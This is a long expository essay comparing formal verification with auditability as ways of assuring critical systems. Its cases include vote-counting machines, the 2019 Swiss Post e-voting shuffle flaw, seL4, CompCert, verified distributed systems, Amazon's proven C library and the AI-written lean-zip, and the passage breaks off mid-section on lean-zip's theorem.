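# Auditability and formal verification as ways to assure critical computing systems

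## What do "formally verified" and "auditable" mean?

Formal verification and auditability are two ways to give people grounds for relying on a computer system whose failure would do serious harm, such as an operating system, a payment ledger or a vote-counting machine. To formally verify a program or design is to prove mathematically that it meets a precise written statement of what it must do. A computer usually checks the proof. A system is auditable if other people can determine whether it worked correctly and, if it did not, why. Formal verification comes from mathematical logic and computer science, while auditability comes from accounting, where an audit is an official examination of the books.

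Vote-counting machines illustrate both terms well because their task is easy to state and engineers have built them with either property alone, with both, and with neither.

### Proving that a machine counts correctly

A machine that counts votes for a single office runs a program that turns ballot records into a total for each candidate. Before anyone can prove anything about the program, someone has to write a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. For the simplest kind of election, the specification is that if the ballots are b₁, …, bₙ, then for every candidate c the reported total T(c) must equal the number of ballots i for which bᵢ = c.

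Suppose the program starts every total at zero and goes through the ballots in order, adding one to the total of whichever candidate the ballot names. We can prove by induction that after k ballots, each candidate's total equals the number of the first k ballots that name that candidate. This holds at k = 0, when every total is zero. If it holds after k ballots, the next ballot adds one to the total of the candidate it names and leaves the other totals unchanged, so it also holds after k + 1. It therefore holds after all n ballots, which is the specification. The proof doesn't depend on how many ballots there are or who is standing, so it covers every election the machine could count.

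*Verification of E-Voting Algorithms in Dafny* (Büttner, Dießl and colleagues, 2025) presents four vote-counting methods written in Dafny, a programming language in which the specification sits beside the code and an automatic solver looks for a proof that the code meets it. One of the four is instant-runoff voting, where voters rank the candidates and the count removes the weakest candidate each round until somebody has a majority. The specification's preconditions, which apply to the input, require every ranking to name only real candidates and none of them twice. Its postconditions, which apply to the output, require that any winner the program returns wins under a round-by-round definition of winning, and that if the program returns no winner, no candidate wins under that definition. The guarantee about the output holds only for input that meets the preconditions.

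People make mistakes in proofs, especially long ones, so many projects use a proof checker (or kernel), the small program inside a proof tool that accepts or rejects a proof. In *Counting by the Book*, Horowitz (2026) wrote a specification of the counting rules for Alaska's elections, where voters also rank candidates, and a program that counts the ballots. Horowitz then used the kernel of a tool called Lean to check a proof that the program yields exactly the winners and elimination orders that the specification permits.

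That theorem takes the ballot records as given. If a scanner misread a ballot, or the code that loads the records garbled one, the program would correctly count the wrong data. The trusted computing base is everything the proof does not cover that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. For a counting machine, it normally includes the hardware, the operating system and the compiler, which translates source code into instructions the processor can run. It can also include simple code. Büttner and colleagues built a voting website around their proven counters, and in one version ordinary hand-written code checks the preconditions before the counter runs. They warn that a bug in those checks could make the proven part behave incorrectly.

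A specification can also be wrong, and proving that a program meets it will not reveal the error. Checking that a specification matches what people need is a separate job, called validation. The two ranked-choice counters, for example, are both provably correct against their own specifications but handle ties differently. If the last two candidates tie, the Dafny counter eliminates both and reports no winner, while Horowitz's specification permits either to win because Alaska's law leaves ties to a separate procedure. The Dafny precondition also excludes any ballot that ranks a candidate twice, as 34,836 of the Alaskan ballot records that Horowitz studied do.

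One of those ballots, from 2022, ranked Nick Begich first, second and third, and Sarah Palin fourth. Alaska's regulations require officials to count Begich at the highest ranking and "disregard" the others. They do not specify whether the disregarded marks become blanks, which matters because two blanks in a row make a ballot inactive. Under Horowitz's reading of the law, the vote passes to Palin once Begich is eliminated. The state's published results are consistent with a rule that drops the ballot from the count. The two sets of rules treat 75 ballot records differently across 115 contests, but they produce the same winners. Horowitz points out that nobody can prove that the specification matches the statute, so a reader has to judge whether it does.

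In Oakland, California, in 2022, officials declared the wrong candidate the winner of a school board seat because somebody had configured the counting software to treat one class of badly marked ballots incorrectly.

### Auditing a machine that has counted

In an audit, someone independent of the party being examined checks its records, code or conduct against stated criteria. The evidence is anything the auditor can inspect, such as paper ballots, stored vote records, logs, source code and the accounts of the officials who ran the polling place. In the most common election audit, officials simply compare the number of ballots cast with the number of voters who checked in. A more thorough audit compares a hand count of paper ballots with the machine's totals.

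An audit trail is the set of records a system leaves from which others can reconstruct its actions. NIST's *Report of the Auditability Working Group* (2010), a preliminary paper from the US standards institute for the committee that drafts federal voting-machine guidelines, illustrates the limits of such records with digital signatures. A signature can show that nobody has altered a vote record since the machine made it, but not that the machine recorded the vote the voter entered. If a trail comes entirely from the software being audited, it may be complete and well protected but wrong from the first entry. Many election specialists therefore want software independence, the property that an undetected software fault cannot cause an undetectable error in the result.

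The working group defined auditability as a kind of transparency that lets people check that a voting system "has operated correctly in an election" and, if it hasn't, find out why. It then separated several abilities that the word tends to blur together. Finding out why two totals disagree is harder than noticing that they do. In the report's example, the cause was a precinct that uploaded its figures under the wrong precinct number. Correcting the result is harder still, because it requires surviving records good enough to reconstruct the right answer. A machine may therefore be good at revealing errors but bad at helping people explain or correct them.

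For AI systems, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define auditability as a system's capacity to be independently assessed for compliance with ethical, legal and technical standards throughout its lifecycle. They attribute this capacity mostly to documentation, traceable data and access to logs. They distinguish auditability from transparency (information about the system is available) and explainability (people can understand how it reaches its decisions). Both help an auditor, but a system can be auditable without being inherently transparent or explainable.

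Under the voting definition, an audit checks whether the machine got a particular election right, while under the AI definition it checks whether a system and the organisation behind it comply with a standard. A developer could keep every document the standard requires even though its model gave someone a bad answer, so the voting definition is more demanding when a particular result is at stake.

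Audits also vary in how independent they are. Verma and colleagues distinguish internal audits, done by a company's own audit team, from external audits, done by outside bodies. Internal audits can improve a product before release, but outsiders tend not to find them credible, partly because companies rarely share the results.

### Every run, or this one

A proof about a vote-counting program establishes that, for every set of ballots that meets the preconditions, the program's output satisfies the specification, provided that the trusted computing base works. The proof covers all runs, and people can complete it before the machine counts any votes. If the trusted computing base fails on election night, for example because of a faulty memory chip, the proof remains valid but gives no assurance about that night's result.

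An audit, by contrast, produces a finding about particular runs, a particular version of the code or someone's conduct. For example, it might find that a voting machine's totals matched the paper records in one precinct on one election night. The finding usually comes after the event and rests on evidence, which is only as reliable as the custody of the records. It does not guarantee anything about the next election, when the software may have changed.

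Auditability is weaker than either, since it means only that such a finding is possible. A voting machine with a box of paper ballots is auditable even if nobody ever opens the box, and its totals may be wrong. NIST draws a similar distinction in its discussion of software assurance, the general name for efforts to make software trustworthy in the first place. Proof is a demanding form of software assurance. Software assurance makes recording errors less likely, but it does not provide a way to audit an election's records.

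Formal verification and auditing overlap in one case. Besides the general theorem, Horowitz proved the outcomes of individual elections from the published ballot records, including the 192,289 ballots of Alaska's 2022 special election. Like audits, these proofs cover single runs after the event, and they still depend on the ballot records being right.

Neither property implies the other, and voting machines illustrate all four combinations. In *On Voting Machine Design for Verification and Testability*, Sturton, Jha and colleagues describe a prototype touchscreen machine from 2009 that they built directly in hardware, without an operating system. They applied model checking, in which a tool explores every state a finite design can reach and looks for one that violates a stated property, to the actual circuit code rather than a simplified version of it. But the design keeps votes only in electronic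 memory. If someone had swapped the chip or altered the memory, observers would have had no independent record to check the votes against.

*Development, Formal Verification, and Evaluation of an E-Voting System With VVPAT* (Villafiorita, Weldemariam and Tiella, 2009) describes ProVotE, a touchscreen voting machine for the Italian province of Trento. The team model-checked its control logic against 41 properties, including that the stored vote must be empty when a new voter begins. To create a voter-verified paper audit trail (VVPAT), the machine prints each vote behind glass, and the voter accepts or rejects the printout before it drops into a box. About 28,000 people used ProVotE in trials, and the team always recounted the printouts, usually by scanning barcodes. Voters cannot read barcodes, so the occasional hand recounts were the better check.

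| | Auditable | Not auditable |
|---|---|---|
| **Proven** | ProVotE (Villafiorita and colleagues): model-checked control logic, and a printout of each vote that the voter has seen | The prototype of Sturton and colleagues: model-checked circuit code, and votes only in electronic memory |
| **Not proven** | An optical scanner with ordinary software: voters mark paper ballots, and officials can recount them | A paperless touchscreen machine with ordinary software: no independent record of any vote |

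In the top row, "proven" always refers to only part of the machine. Sturton and colleagues did not prove the module that draws the screen. The ProVotE proofs leave out the operating system and device drivers. Villafiorita and colleagues add that their list of properties may be incomplete and that the tool that translated the design into code may have bugs.

Most commercial equipment belongs in the bottom row. NIST's working group wrote that with paperless machines, neither observers nor election officials can confirm for themselves that the equipment worked properly in any particular election. Alaska's counting software is also unproven as far as the public can tell, because it is proprietary and outsiders cannot inspect it. But the state publishes its ballot records, and Horowitz used them to build a count that reproduces all 22 published round-by-round reports. So outsiders can audit the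 counting step in Alaska, though they cannot tell from the published records alone whether the scanners read the ballots correctly.

### Where testing fits

Testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing its outputs with the correct ones. It shows how the program behaves only in the runs that were tried. The voting machine prototype built by Sturton and colleagues allows 8 contests with 12 candidates each, so a voter who picks one candidate in every contest can fill in the ballot in 12⁸ ways, or about 430 million, which is more than any election office will try. That count leaves out voters who change their selections along the way.

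They got around this by combining proof with testing. They proved that the machine always responds to the same touches in the same way, and that selections in one contest never affect another. Given these and a few similar properties, a set of tests that grows with 12 × 8 instead of 12⁸ is enough to cover every possible session. People carried out the tests because nobody had a workable way to specify formally what a voter expects on seeing a name in a box on a screen, so the testing also served as validation.

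Testing examines how a machine behaves, whereas an audit examines the records of an election. In parallel testing, election officials cast practice votes on a machine under conditions as close as possible to real voting. NIST's working group allowed that this is arguably an audit method, but noted that it does not examine the election's records. Malicious software that could recognise a test would behave correctly until the test was over. Testing remains hard to replace for finding accidental faults, even in a machine backed by proofs. The ProVotE team still had to test whether the printer cut the paper when the software sent the command.

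## Why is one so often taken for the other?

Much of the confusion comes from the word "verification". In computer science, it usually means proving that a program meets its specification. Accountants verify an asset by confirming that it exists, for example by counting the stock in a warehouse. Election officials verify voting software by checking that the copy on a machine is the certified version, but this doesn't show whether the certified version works. Someone auditing an AI company might verify its claim to have run a safety test by looking for the test records, though the reliability of that check depends on the access the company grants. Most people would call these last three activities auditing, since none of them involves a mathematical proof.

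The word "audit" is used just as loosely. For accountants, it means an independent review of financial records. In an operating system, auditing means logging events such as logins and file changes, and the log counts as an audit trail even if nobody reads it. Security firms sell "code audits", in which people read source code to look for mistakes, often before the program has any users.

Verifiability was described in both senses on the same day in Switzerland, where some cantons (the country's member states) let people vote online. On 12 March 2019, the Federal Chancellery, which regulates online voting, described it in *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* as "a way of determining by means of mathematical proofs whether votes have been manipulated". The postal company Swiss Post, which supplied the voting system, wrote in *Error in the source code discovered and rectified*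 that universal verifiability "can be compared to recounting physical ballots". The Chancellery's description sounds like formal verification, and Swiss Post's sounds like an audit. There was also disagreement about who does the checking: Swiss Post gave the job to the electoral authorities, whereas Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019) wrote in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* that any member of the public should be able to do it.

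People working on Swiss online voting have used "audit" just as broadly. In *Review of Electronic Voting Protocols, Models and Proofs*, Basin and Capkun (2017) used it for their examination of mathematical proofs. In OCD CH's *Examination of the Swiss Internet voting system*, a contractor used it for an examination whose evidence included company documents and interview statements.

The word "proof" also causes confusion, because cryptographers use it for two things. One is a theorem about a protocol (the steps that programs follow when they exchange messages), which covers every election. The other is a transcript, a block of data that a program outputs during a single election so that a checker can confirm the program did a particular step correctly. A transcript is evidence about one run, so it belongs with auditing even though it is mathematical.

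### The Swiss Post case

Scytl (2015), a company that sold online voting software, promised "full verifiability" when it announced its partnership with Swiss Post. Four cantons began using version 1.0 of the resulting system, sVote, in 2016. Its certification covered up to half of a canton's voters and required individual verifiability. Each voter received a sheet of secret codes by post, one for each possible choice, and after voting online compared the codes on the screen with those on the sheet. If malicious software on the voter's computer had changed the vote, the codes were supposed to differ.

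In 2018, Swiss Post proposed version 2.1 for all voters, which required universal verifiability as well. Any system that decrypts individual votes has to separate them from the voters' names first. In version 2.1, a series of servers shuffled and re-encrypted the encrypted votes so that nobody could match the output to the input. A dishonest server could use the shuffle to swap in its own votes, so each server had to produce a transcript showing that its output contained exactly the votes it had received. Auditors then used a program to check the transcripts. The guarantee was supposed to hold as long as at least one server-side component was honest.

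The Swiss government required suppliers of universally verifiable systems to publish their source code, and Swiss Post did so on 7 February 2019. Researchers who signed up for access had to agree not to publish a vulnerability until 45 days after their last exchange with the owners about it. Lewis, Pereira and Teague would not accept the conditions and worked from a copy circulating online.

Lewis and colleagues found that an authority running one of the shuffling servers could alter votes and still produce a transcript that passed the check. The transcripts relied on commitments, which let a server fix a value without revealing it and are meant to stop the server from changing it later. But a server that knows certain secret numbers behind the scheme's public settings can still change the value. The software let each server generate its own settings without requiring evidence that it hadn't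 kept the secrets. Lewis and colleagues published example transcripts in which they had changed the votes and the check still passed. They added that no change to the audit process alone could reveal such manipulation, because the settings had to come with evidence that nobody knew the secrets. They saw no evidence either way on whether the flaw was deliberate. The cryptographers Thomas Haines and Rolf Haenni found it independently.

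Swiss Post accepted the finding but said an attacker would have needed control of its secured infrastructure and help from several insiders. This was a weak defence, since universal verifiability is meant to protect an election from insiders. Swiss Post also said the error had been known since 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it. Scytl (2019) disputed this account two days later. The Federal Chancellery concluded that the system did not comply with the law and said it would review its certification procedures.

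Cryptographers had already proven a good deal about the protocol. In 2017, Basin and Capkun found five ways in which the proofs that Swiss Post and Scytl had submitted fell short of the Chancellery's requirements, but after a substantial revision they concluded that the proofs conformed. In 2018, Scytl produced a proof of complete verifiability (individual and universal together) for version 2.1. Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to think that this proof contained an error. However, it assumed that the shuffle transcripts were sound, based on an informal reading of a theorem by two other cryptographers, and did not model how the servers generated their settings. That theorem held only if nobody knew the secrets, and the software did nothing to ensure this.

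Further problems soon emerged. *How not to prove your election outcome* (Haines, Lewis and colleagues) describes false transcripts at almost every stage of version 2.1. In one case, malicious software on a voter's computer could submit a nonsense vote while the voter received all the right codes. Version 1.0, which the four cantons were using, had a weakness of this kind. Swiss Post announced that it was suspending the system in *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (29 March 2019). It ruled out past manipulation on the grounds that invalid votes would have shown up when officials decrypted the ballot box.

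Scytl's software in New South Wales, Australia, had another of the weaknesses, and officials there installed an emergency patch during a state election, according to Open Privacy's *Research into Cryptographic Vulnerabilities*. Scytl's code there was not open to public review at the time. Haines and colleagues think the flaw would probably have gone unnoticed through the election if Switzerland had not required publication.

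### Swiss online voting since 2019

In June 2019, the Swiss government cited the findings when it delayed plans to make online voting a regular option. Swiss Post's *An e-voting system for Switzerland and by Switzerland* describes how the company took over development that autumn and later bought the rights to the source code from Scytl. Cantons have used the new system since 2023, according to Swiss Post.

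The approval process has also changed. Under the present rules, described in the Federal Chancellery's *Examination of systems*, the Chancellery commissions independent experts to examine the protocol, the software and how Swiss Post and the cantons run it, and to try to break in. The source code must be public, and cantons must offer a permanent reward scheme for people who report flaws. In a public intrusion test in July 2026, participants submitted 85 reports, of which Swiss Post confirmed six and rated one "high", according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026).

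The mathematical work has progressed more slowly than the software. In July 2024, Haines judged in *Final Report on Releases 1.4.0 to 1.4.3* that the system still did not comply with the legal requirements for clear specifications and proven security. Haines and Pereira (2026) found in *Final Report on Releases 1.5.0, 1.5.1, and 1.5.2* that the implementation was still improving but that Swiss Post had put off most of the open issues to version 2.0. They considered it sensible to delay repairing the cryptographic proof until a planned redesign of the protocol. Meanwhile, voters in five cantons are due to be able to vote online on 29 November 2026, according to cash.ch's *Bei E-Voting wollen Post und Swisscom künftig zusammenarbeiten*.

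Verifiability can expose a changed vote, but it cannot recover votes that officials are unable to decrypt. In March 2026, officials in the canton of Basel City could not decrypt 2,048 online votes because of irregularities in the use of PIN-protected USB sticks, as reported in Swissinfo's *E-voting authorised in three cantons for July 14 vote* (the vote was in fact on 14 June). The failure did not involve altered votes, and the Chancellery saw no connection with Swiss Post's system. Basel City suspended its trials until the end of the year.

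### Four mistaken inferences

An auditable system may never have been audited, though it is natural to assume that it has. Verifiable voting exposes fraud only if people carry out the checks. Scytl reported in *Source code for 2019 NSW state election online voting released* that nearly half of the New South Wales voters who used its system checked their vote with the official app, so more than half did not. In Switzerland, auditors are responsible for checking transcripts, and Haines complained in 2024 that their instructions were unclear. For instance, they were supposed to compare the verified result with the announced one, but he could not work out how they would see the result in the checking program. Swiss Post had largely dealt with the problems in the instructions by January 2026. Published code can also go unread. Haines and Pereira did not exhaustively check the changes to the specification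 and code in the releases they reviewed, because the changes came to more than 100,000 lines.

Passing an audit doesn't make a system correct, either. Scytl told the researchers that sVote already contained code for generating the settings safely, but the system wasn't using it. As far as Haines and colleagues knew, none of the official audits had found this. A competent audit can also miss a fault because it tests for something else. Around 3,200 people took part in the 2019 intrusion test, and none of the 16 findings that officials confirmed was critical. By the end of March, however, people who read the source code had reported three critical errors. The intrusion testers were trying to break in from outside, but the shuffle flaw gave power to someone already inside. Closer scrutiny since 2021 has also missed flaws. In 2024, Haines reported one that had been there for several years and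 let an adversary remove entire ballot boxes from the result undetected.

People also expect a proof to convince outsiders, but most voters cannot read one, and experts can misjudge what it covers. Swiss Post publishes models of its protocol for ProVerif, a tool that searches for proofs automatically and assumes the underlying cryptography is perfect. In *Review of the Symbolic Models V1.4 of the Swiss Post Voting System*, Radomirović, Boureanu and Schneider (2025) ran all the models and got the expected results, then noticed that a function meant to check whether a ballot's transcript was valid always returned "true". It did the calculation but ignored the result, so the modelled system would have accepted a ballot with a false transcript. Voters told only that the proofs had passed could not have known this. The reviewers classed the issue as minor, but it was also in the 2024 models, which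 the same three people had reviewed.

A proof can fail to convince people even when its conclusion is probably right. Haines believed that the Swiss Post system met its definition of privacy, but found that the written proof did not show this. One step depended on a participant not knowing a secret key, but the same participant had to use that key elsewhere in the argument.

Finally, people assume that the version somebody proved is the version that is running. In Scytl's 2018 proof report, the method for showing that the servers had decrypted votes correctly appeared to be sound. But the software used a different method, which allowed a dishonest server to replace valid votes with nonsense and still pass the check. A proof can also cover software that is no longer in use. When Larraia, Finogina and Costa (2022) published a proof of complete verifiability for sVote 2.2.1, no canton was using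 sVote. Engineers can show that a proof applies to a running program, but that takes work beyond the proof.

### The case for treating them as one

There is still a good argument that proof and audit are less separate than this suggests. A machine-checked proof is a file that other people can download, read and run through the checker. Unless the checker has a bug, they don't need to trust the author's reasoning, whereas most auditors have to trust the records they receive. Radomirović and colleagues did this with the ProVerif models. They were independent and compared the evidence with a stated specification, so their work counts as an audit. They could find the faulty ballot check because Swiss Post had published its model in a precise form. Haines and colleagues likewise value formal proofs for clarifying assumptions and giving others an argument to check, though they insist that proofs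 are "a part of the scrutiny process not a substitute for open scrutiny".

I think this argument is right about proofs and wrong about the systems they describe.

Anyone with the circuit code could repeat the model checking of Sturton and colleagues' paperless prototype, but they could not learn from it whether the prototype had recorded a particular election correctly. The shuffle transcripts come closer to combining formal verification with auditing, since they are mathematical and each one concerns a particular election. But they work as audit evidence only if the theorem behind them applies to the software that produced them, which it did not in 2019.

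## What does a proof of correctness establish, and where have proven systems failed?

A proof of correctness establishes that, under stated assumptions, a program's behaviour satisfies its specification for every permitted input. The theorem behind the Swiss vote shuffle had this form, but it gave no protection in 2019 because the software broke one of the theorem's assumptions. A proof's value therefore depends on how often its assumptions fail in practice. Researchers have tested several proven systems hard enough to give a partial answer.

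### The form of the claim

Logicians write the correctness claim for a piece of code C as {P} C {Q}, where P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition. It means that if P holds when C starts, Q holds when C finishes. Code that runs forever satisfies this trivially, so proving that a program finishes takes a separate argument.

In *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification*, Baumann, Beckert and colleagues (2012) give a small example from their work on PikeOS, an operating-system core used in aircraft. A function takes an array of integers and returns the smallest. Its precondition is that the array has at least one element and that the running program has access to it. Its postcondition is that the result is no greater than any element and that it equals one of the elements. The second part of the postcondition would be easy to forget, but without it, a function that always returned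 the lowest number the machine can represent would be provably correct.

Such a function normally uses a loop, and a proof about a loop needs an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. Here the invariant is that the result so far is the smallest element examined so far. Once the loop has examined every element, the invariant implies the postcondition. The statement about the first k ballots in the proof of the vote counter was the same kind of invariant. Baumann and colleagues used a tool that works much like Dafny, with engineers writing the invariants into the code as annotations.

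### A correct proof about the wrong machine

Binary search finds a value in a sorted array by repeatedly halving the range where it could be. The program keeps two positions, lo and hi, and the invariant is that the value, if it is in the array, lies between them. On each pass, the program looks at the midpoint m = (lo + hi)/2, rounded down, and discards the half that cannot contain the value. The proof requires lo ≤ m ≤ hi, which follows from halving 2lo ≤ lo + hi ≤ 2hi, since lo ≤ hi.

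This is true of integers in mathematics, which have no upper limit, but a signed 32-bit integer in a computer cannot exceed 2,147,483,647. Suppose lo = 1,500,000,000 and hi = 2,000,000,000. Both are below the limit, but their sum of 3,500,000,000 is above it, and on a typical machine it wraps around to 3,500,000,000 − 2³² = −794,967,296. Half of that is −397,483,648, so the program looks for an array element at a negative position. Writing the midpoint as lo + (hi − lo)/2 avoids the problem, because no intermediate value exceeds hi. Java's standard library contained the faulty version for about nine years, until Joshua Bloch, who had written it, publicised the bug in 2006. The sum overflows only in arrays of more than a billion elements, which few people had tried.

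The proof's model of the machine was wrong, although the proof itself contains no mistake. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) lists finite precision among the ways a real computer can violate the assumptions of a formal development.

In 1988, the philosopher James Fetzer generalized from this kind of gap, arguing that a proof can only be about an abstract model of a program and the machine that runs it. We can learn only from experience whether a physical machine behaves like the model, so no proof can guarantee what will happen when the program runs. A more detailed model can replace unbounded integers with 32-bit ones and include the processor and its circuits, but we would still need experience to learn whether the physical machine matches it.

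According to Rushby, most people working on formal verification were unmoved by Fetzer's argument because they already knew about these hazards. To say this is to accept Fetzer's logic and deny only that it was new. A better reply is that all engineering mathematics has the same limitation. A calculation that a bridge will stand is also about a model of the bridge, and engineers respond by finding out how good the model is. Rushby takes roughly this line, arguing that engineers can try to reduce the hazards to a level that matches the risk people accept for the system, rather than ignoring them or making heroic efforts to eliminate them. Fetzer was right that proofs cannot guarantee physical behaviour, but it doesn't follow that they are weak evidence about it.

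### Extending the proof towards the machine

Another response is to narrow the gap. The best-known attempt is seL4, a microkernel, which is the small core of an operating system that controls memory and passes messages between programs. According to *A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (Zhao, 2015), it has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembler, the notation for individual processor instructions. A team at NICTA, an Australian research institute, proved it correct with the proof tool Isabelle/HOL.

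In the proof, an abstract specification describes what each request to the kernel should do, and a more detailed specification adds the data structures and algorithms. The team proved that the abstract specification permits every behaviour of the detailed one, and then that the detailed specification permits every behaviour of the C code. The C code therefore does nothing that the abstract specification rules out.

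The seL4 team found 160 bugs in the C code, 16 during testing and 144 during the proof, according to Zhao. This isn't a fair comparison of the two methods, since we don't know what a test campaign of similar effort would have found. The team estimated that the proof took about 20 person-years, of which about 11 went into seL4 itself and the rest into tools and libraries. Designing and writing the kernel took a little over two.

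When it was announced in 2009, the proof assumed that the compiler, the assembly code, the kernel's startup code and the hardware were all correct. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler by proving that the binary, the instructions the processor runs, matches the C code.

The seL4 team compiled the kernel with gcc, an ordinary C compiler, and checked the output. Using CompCert, a C compiler that already came with a proof, would not have completed the chain of proof. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) quotes an explanation from Gernot Heiser, seL4's lead designer. CompCert's proof uses a different logic from seL4's, and nobody could be certain that the two proofs made the same assumptions about what C programs mean. If the assumptions differed, the combination could be wrong even if each proof was correct.

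### Looking for bugs in proven software

CompCert is proven to preserve a C program's observable behaviour if it compiles the program successfully and the program never does anything whose result the C language leaves undefined. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert and other compilers with Csmith, which generates random C programs. If the same valid program gives different results when compiled by two compilers, at least one of them is wrong. In three years the team reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

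Csmith found bugs in CompCert too at first, but they were of a different kind. The team found none in CompCert's middle end, the stages that optimise a program, although it had found middle-end bugs in all the other compilers. The study calls this striking, in a passage quoted in the blog post *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019). By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time.

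In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several servers and comes with a machine-checked proof that the servers coordinate correctly. The team read the code, tested the systems with duplicated packets and failed disk operations, and checked whether a bug in one also occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs, but none in the coordination protocols, although they spent more than eight months looking for bugs there. Mature unproven systems have many bugs in their coordination protocols.

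For *Verifying Verified Code* (2021), Priya, Zhou and colleagues spent a year re-examining a C library from Amazon Web Services. Amazon had checked more than 20,000 lines of code with 169 "unit proofs", each of which calls one function on arbitrary permitted inputs and tests a postcondition. Amazon's tool used bounded model checking, which covers every execution up to a size limit. Priya and colleagues moved all 169 proofs to a second tool and 153 of them to a third.

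A more recent test examined lean-zip, a data-compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean, with a small fraction of the human effort that went into seL4. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from April 2026, describes using an AI agent to attack the program by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of altered inputs to make it fail. The author first removed the theorems and documentation, in case the agent gave up early on code it knew to be proven. Sixteen fuzzers ran for about 19 hours and executed the program 105,823,818 times. They found no memory faults in the proven code, one in the Lean runtime (the supporting code in every compiled Lean program), and a crash in a part of lean-zip that nobody had proven correct.

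The table below sorts the faults from all these investigations by where they lay. Strictly speaking, the trusted computing base includes the specification and any unproven code that the guarantee depends on, but the last column covers only its other parts, which are the proof tools, the runtime and the machine.

| | Specification | Unproven parts | Rest of the trusted base |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CompCert** (Monniaux and Boulmé) | Incomplete lists of the registers that some instructions overwrite | Errors in interpreting source code and in printing instructions | A wrong model of one processor's memory, in a variant of CompCert |
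| **Three distributed systems** (Fonseca and colleagues) | 2 bugs | 11 bugs | 3 bugs in verification tools |
| **Amazon's C library** (Priya and colleagues) | 6 faults | 1 function that the original tool never saw | None reported |
| **lean-zip** (*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*) | None reported | 1 crash in the archive parser | 1 overflow in the Lean runtime |

The numbers depend partly on where people looked for faults. Fonseca and colleagues excluded operating systems, hardware and the core of the proof tools from their study, while Priya and colleagues focused on specifications. Still, none of the investigations found proven code that contradicted its own theorem.

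It is less clear how much of this is due to the proofs. In a mailing-list message that borrows the study's title, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objected that comparing proven systems with ordinary ones is the wrong test, because the study doesn't answer which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. In lean-zip, the absence of memory faults may be due more to the Lean language than to the theorems. The attacking agent, which did not know that the code was proven, credited Lean's type system with making whole classes of memory bug impossible.

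### Code that the proofs left out

Most of the serious failures occurred in unproven code next to the proven code. In the distributed systems, 11 of the 16 bugs were in what Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer, which connects the proven program to the network and the disk. Nine of those 11 bugs made servers crash or hang.

Verdi's server, for example, assumed that a client's request always arrives in one piece, and crashed when it received half of one. It also separated commands with spaces and line breaks but did not check for these characters inside a command, so a client could insert extra commands. The most damaging bug was in how the server saved its state. The proof assumed that saving and restoring worked, but when the server wrote a snapshot to disk every 1,000 events, it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely written, and a crash at that moment destroyed data.

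Fonseca and colleagues found no shim-layer bugs in IronFleet, which had the fewest unproven components of the three systems. This suggests that extending the proofs would help. Testing the right few hundred lines would also help. The team's test kit, which targets the boundary between proven and unproven code, detects 13 of the 16 bugs.

In CompCert, Monniaux and Boulmé found that most bugs were in the last stage, which expands instructions and prints them as text for another program to assemble. One bug printed the operands of a rarely used arithmetic instruction in the wrong order. Another, on four types of processor, produced wrong code for copying a block of memory, without any warning. A few other bugs were in the first stage, where unproven code reads the source program. In one unusual case, CompCert reserved three bytes for an array that should have had four, because it confused two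 variables with the same name. These are ordinary programming errors, and Monniaux and Boulmé recommend testing every case systematically to catch them.

The lean-zip crash occurred in the code that reads ZIP archives. Each archive records the size of its contents, and the parser requested that much memory without checking the figure against the size of the file. A 156-byte archive with a recorded size of several exabytes was enough to exhaust the computer's memory. The standard unzip program handles such a file correctly. The blog post at first describes all the code left in the stripped-down program as verified, but even the original program had no theorems about the archive parser, so it is easy to overestimate how much of a program a proof covers.

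### Specifications that permit too much

A gap in a specification may do no immediate harm, but it can let a later, harmful change pass verification. IronFleet was supposed to carry out each request exactly once, even if the network delivered it twice, and it did. But its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the program to switch off the handling of duplicates, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correctness did not include exactly-once execution, and they added a comment to the code to make this clear.

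CompCert contained a similar hidden danger. Its description of certain instructions omitted some of the registers (the processor's small internal stores) that they overwrite. The compiler kept nothing important in those registers, so apparently no program went wrong. But according to Monniaux and Boulmé, someone could have added an optimisation that used them, proven it correct and still obtained a compiler that generated wrong code.

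The Amazon library shows how a specification can look thorough and still fail. In one unit proof, somebody had written "and" instead of "or" in the condition that guarded a set of assertions. No number could satisfy the condition, so no run reached the assertions and they could not fail. Amazon's tool reported that the line was never covered, but people seem to have missed this for at least two years. Priya and colleagues found the error with a check for unreachable assertions.

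Another unit proof was meant to confirm that a function detects overflow when it multiplies two numbers, but it tested for overflow in addition instead. To save time, its author had limited one of the numbers to zero or the largest possible value, and the proof passed because the wrong test gives the right answer for those two values. The second tool was fast enough to run the proof without that limit, which revealed the error.

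A third fault was in the definition of a valid byte buffer, which counted a buffer as valid even if it had a stated capacity but no memory. The team discovered it after they changed their model of memory allocation so that a request for memory could fail, as it can on a real computer. Their report led Amazon to review its proofs and fix many similar problems. The main text of the study reports no new bugs in the library, but an appendix describes a function for checking whether a block of memory contains only zeroes. The function breaks a rule of C and can give the wrong answer. Amazon's tool had never examined it because the proofs replaced it with a substitute. Priya and colleagues did not know whether the problem affects the library in real use.

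lean-zip's main theorem, by contrast, is true and useful but easy to read too much into. Write C(d, ℓ) for the result of compressing data d at level ℓ, and D for decompression. The theorem is that for every d smaller than one gigabyte and every ℓ,

D(C(d, ℓ)) = d.

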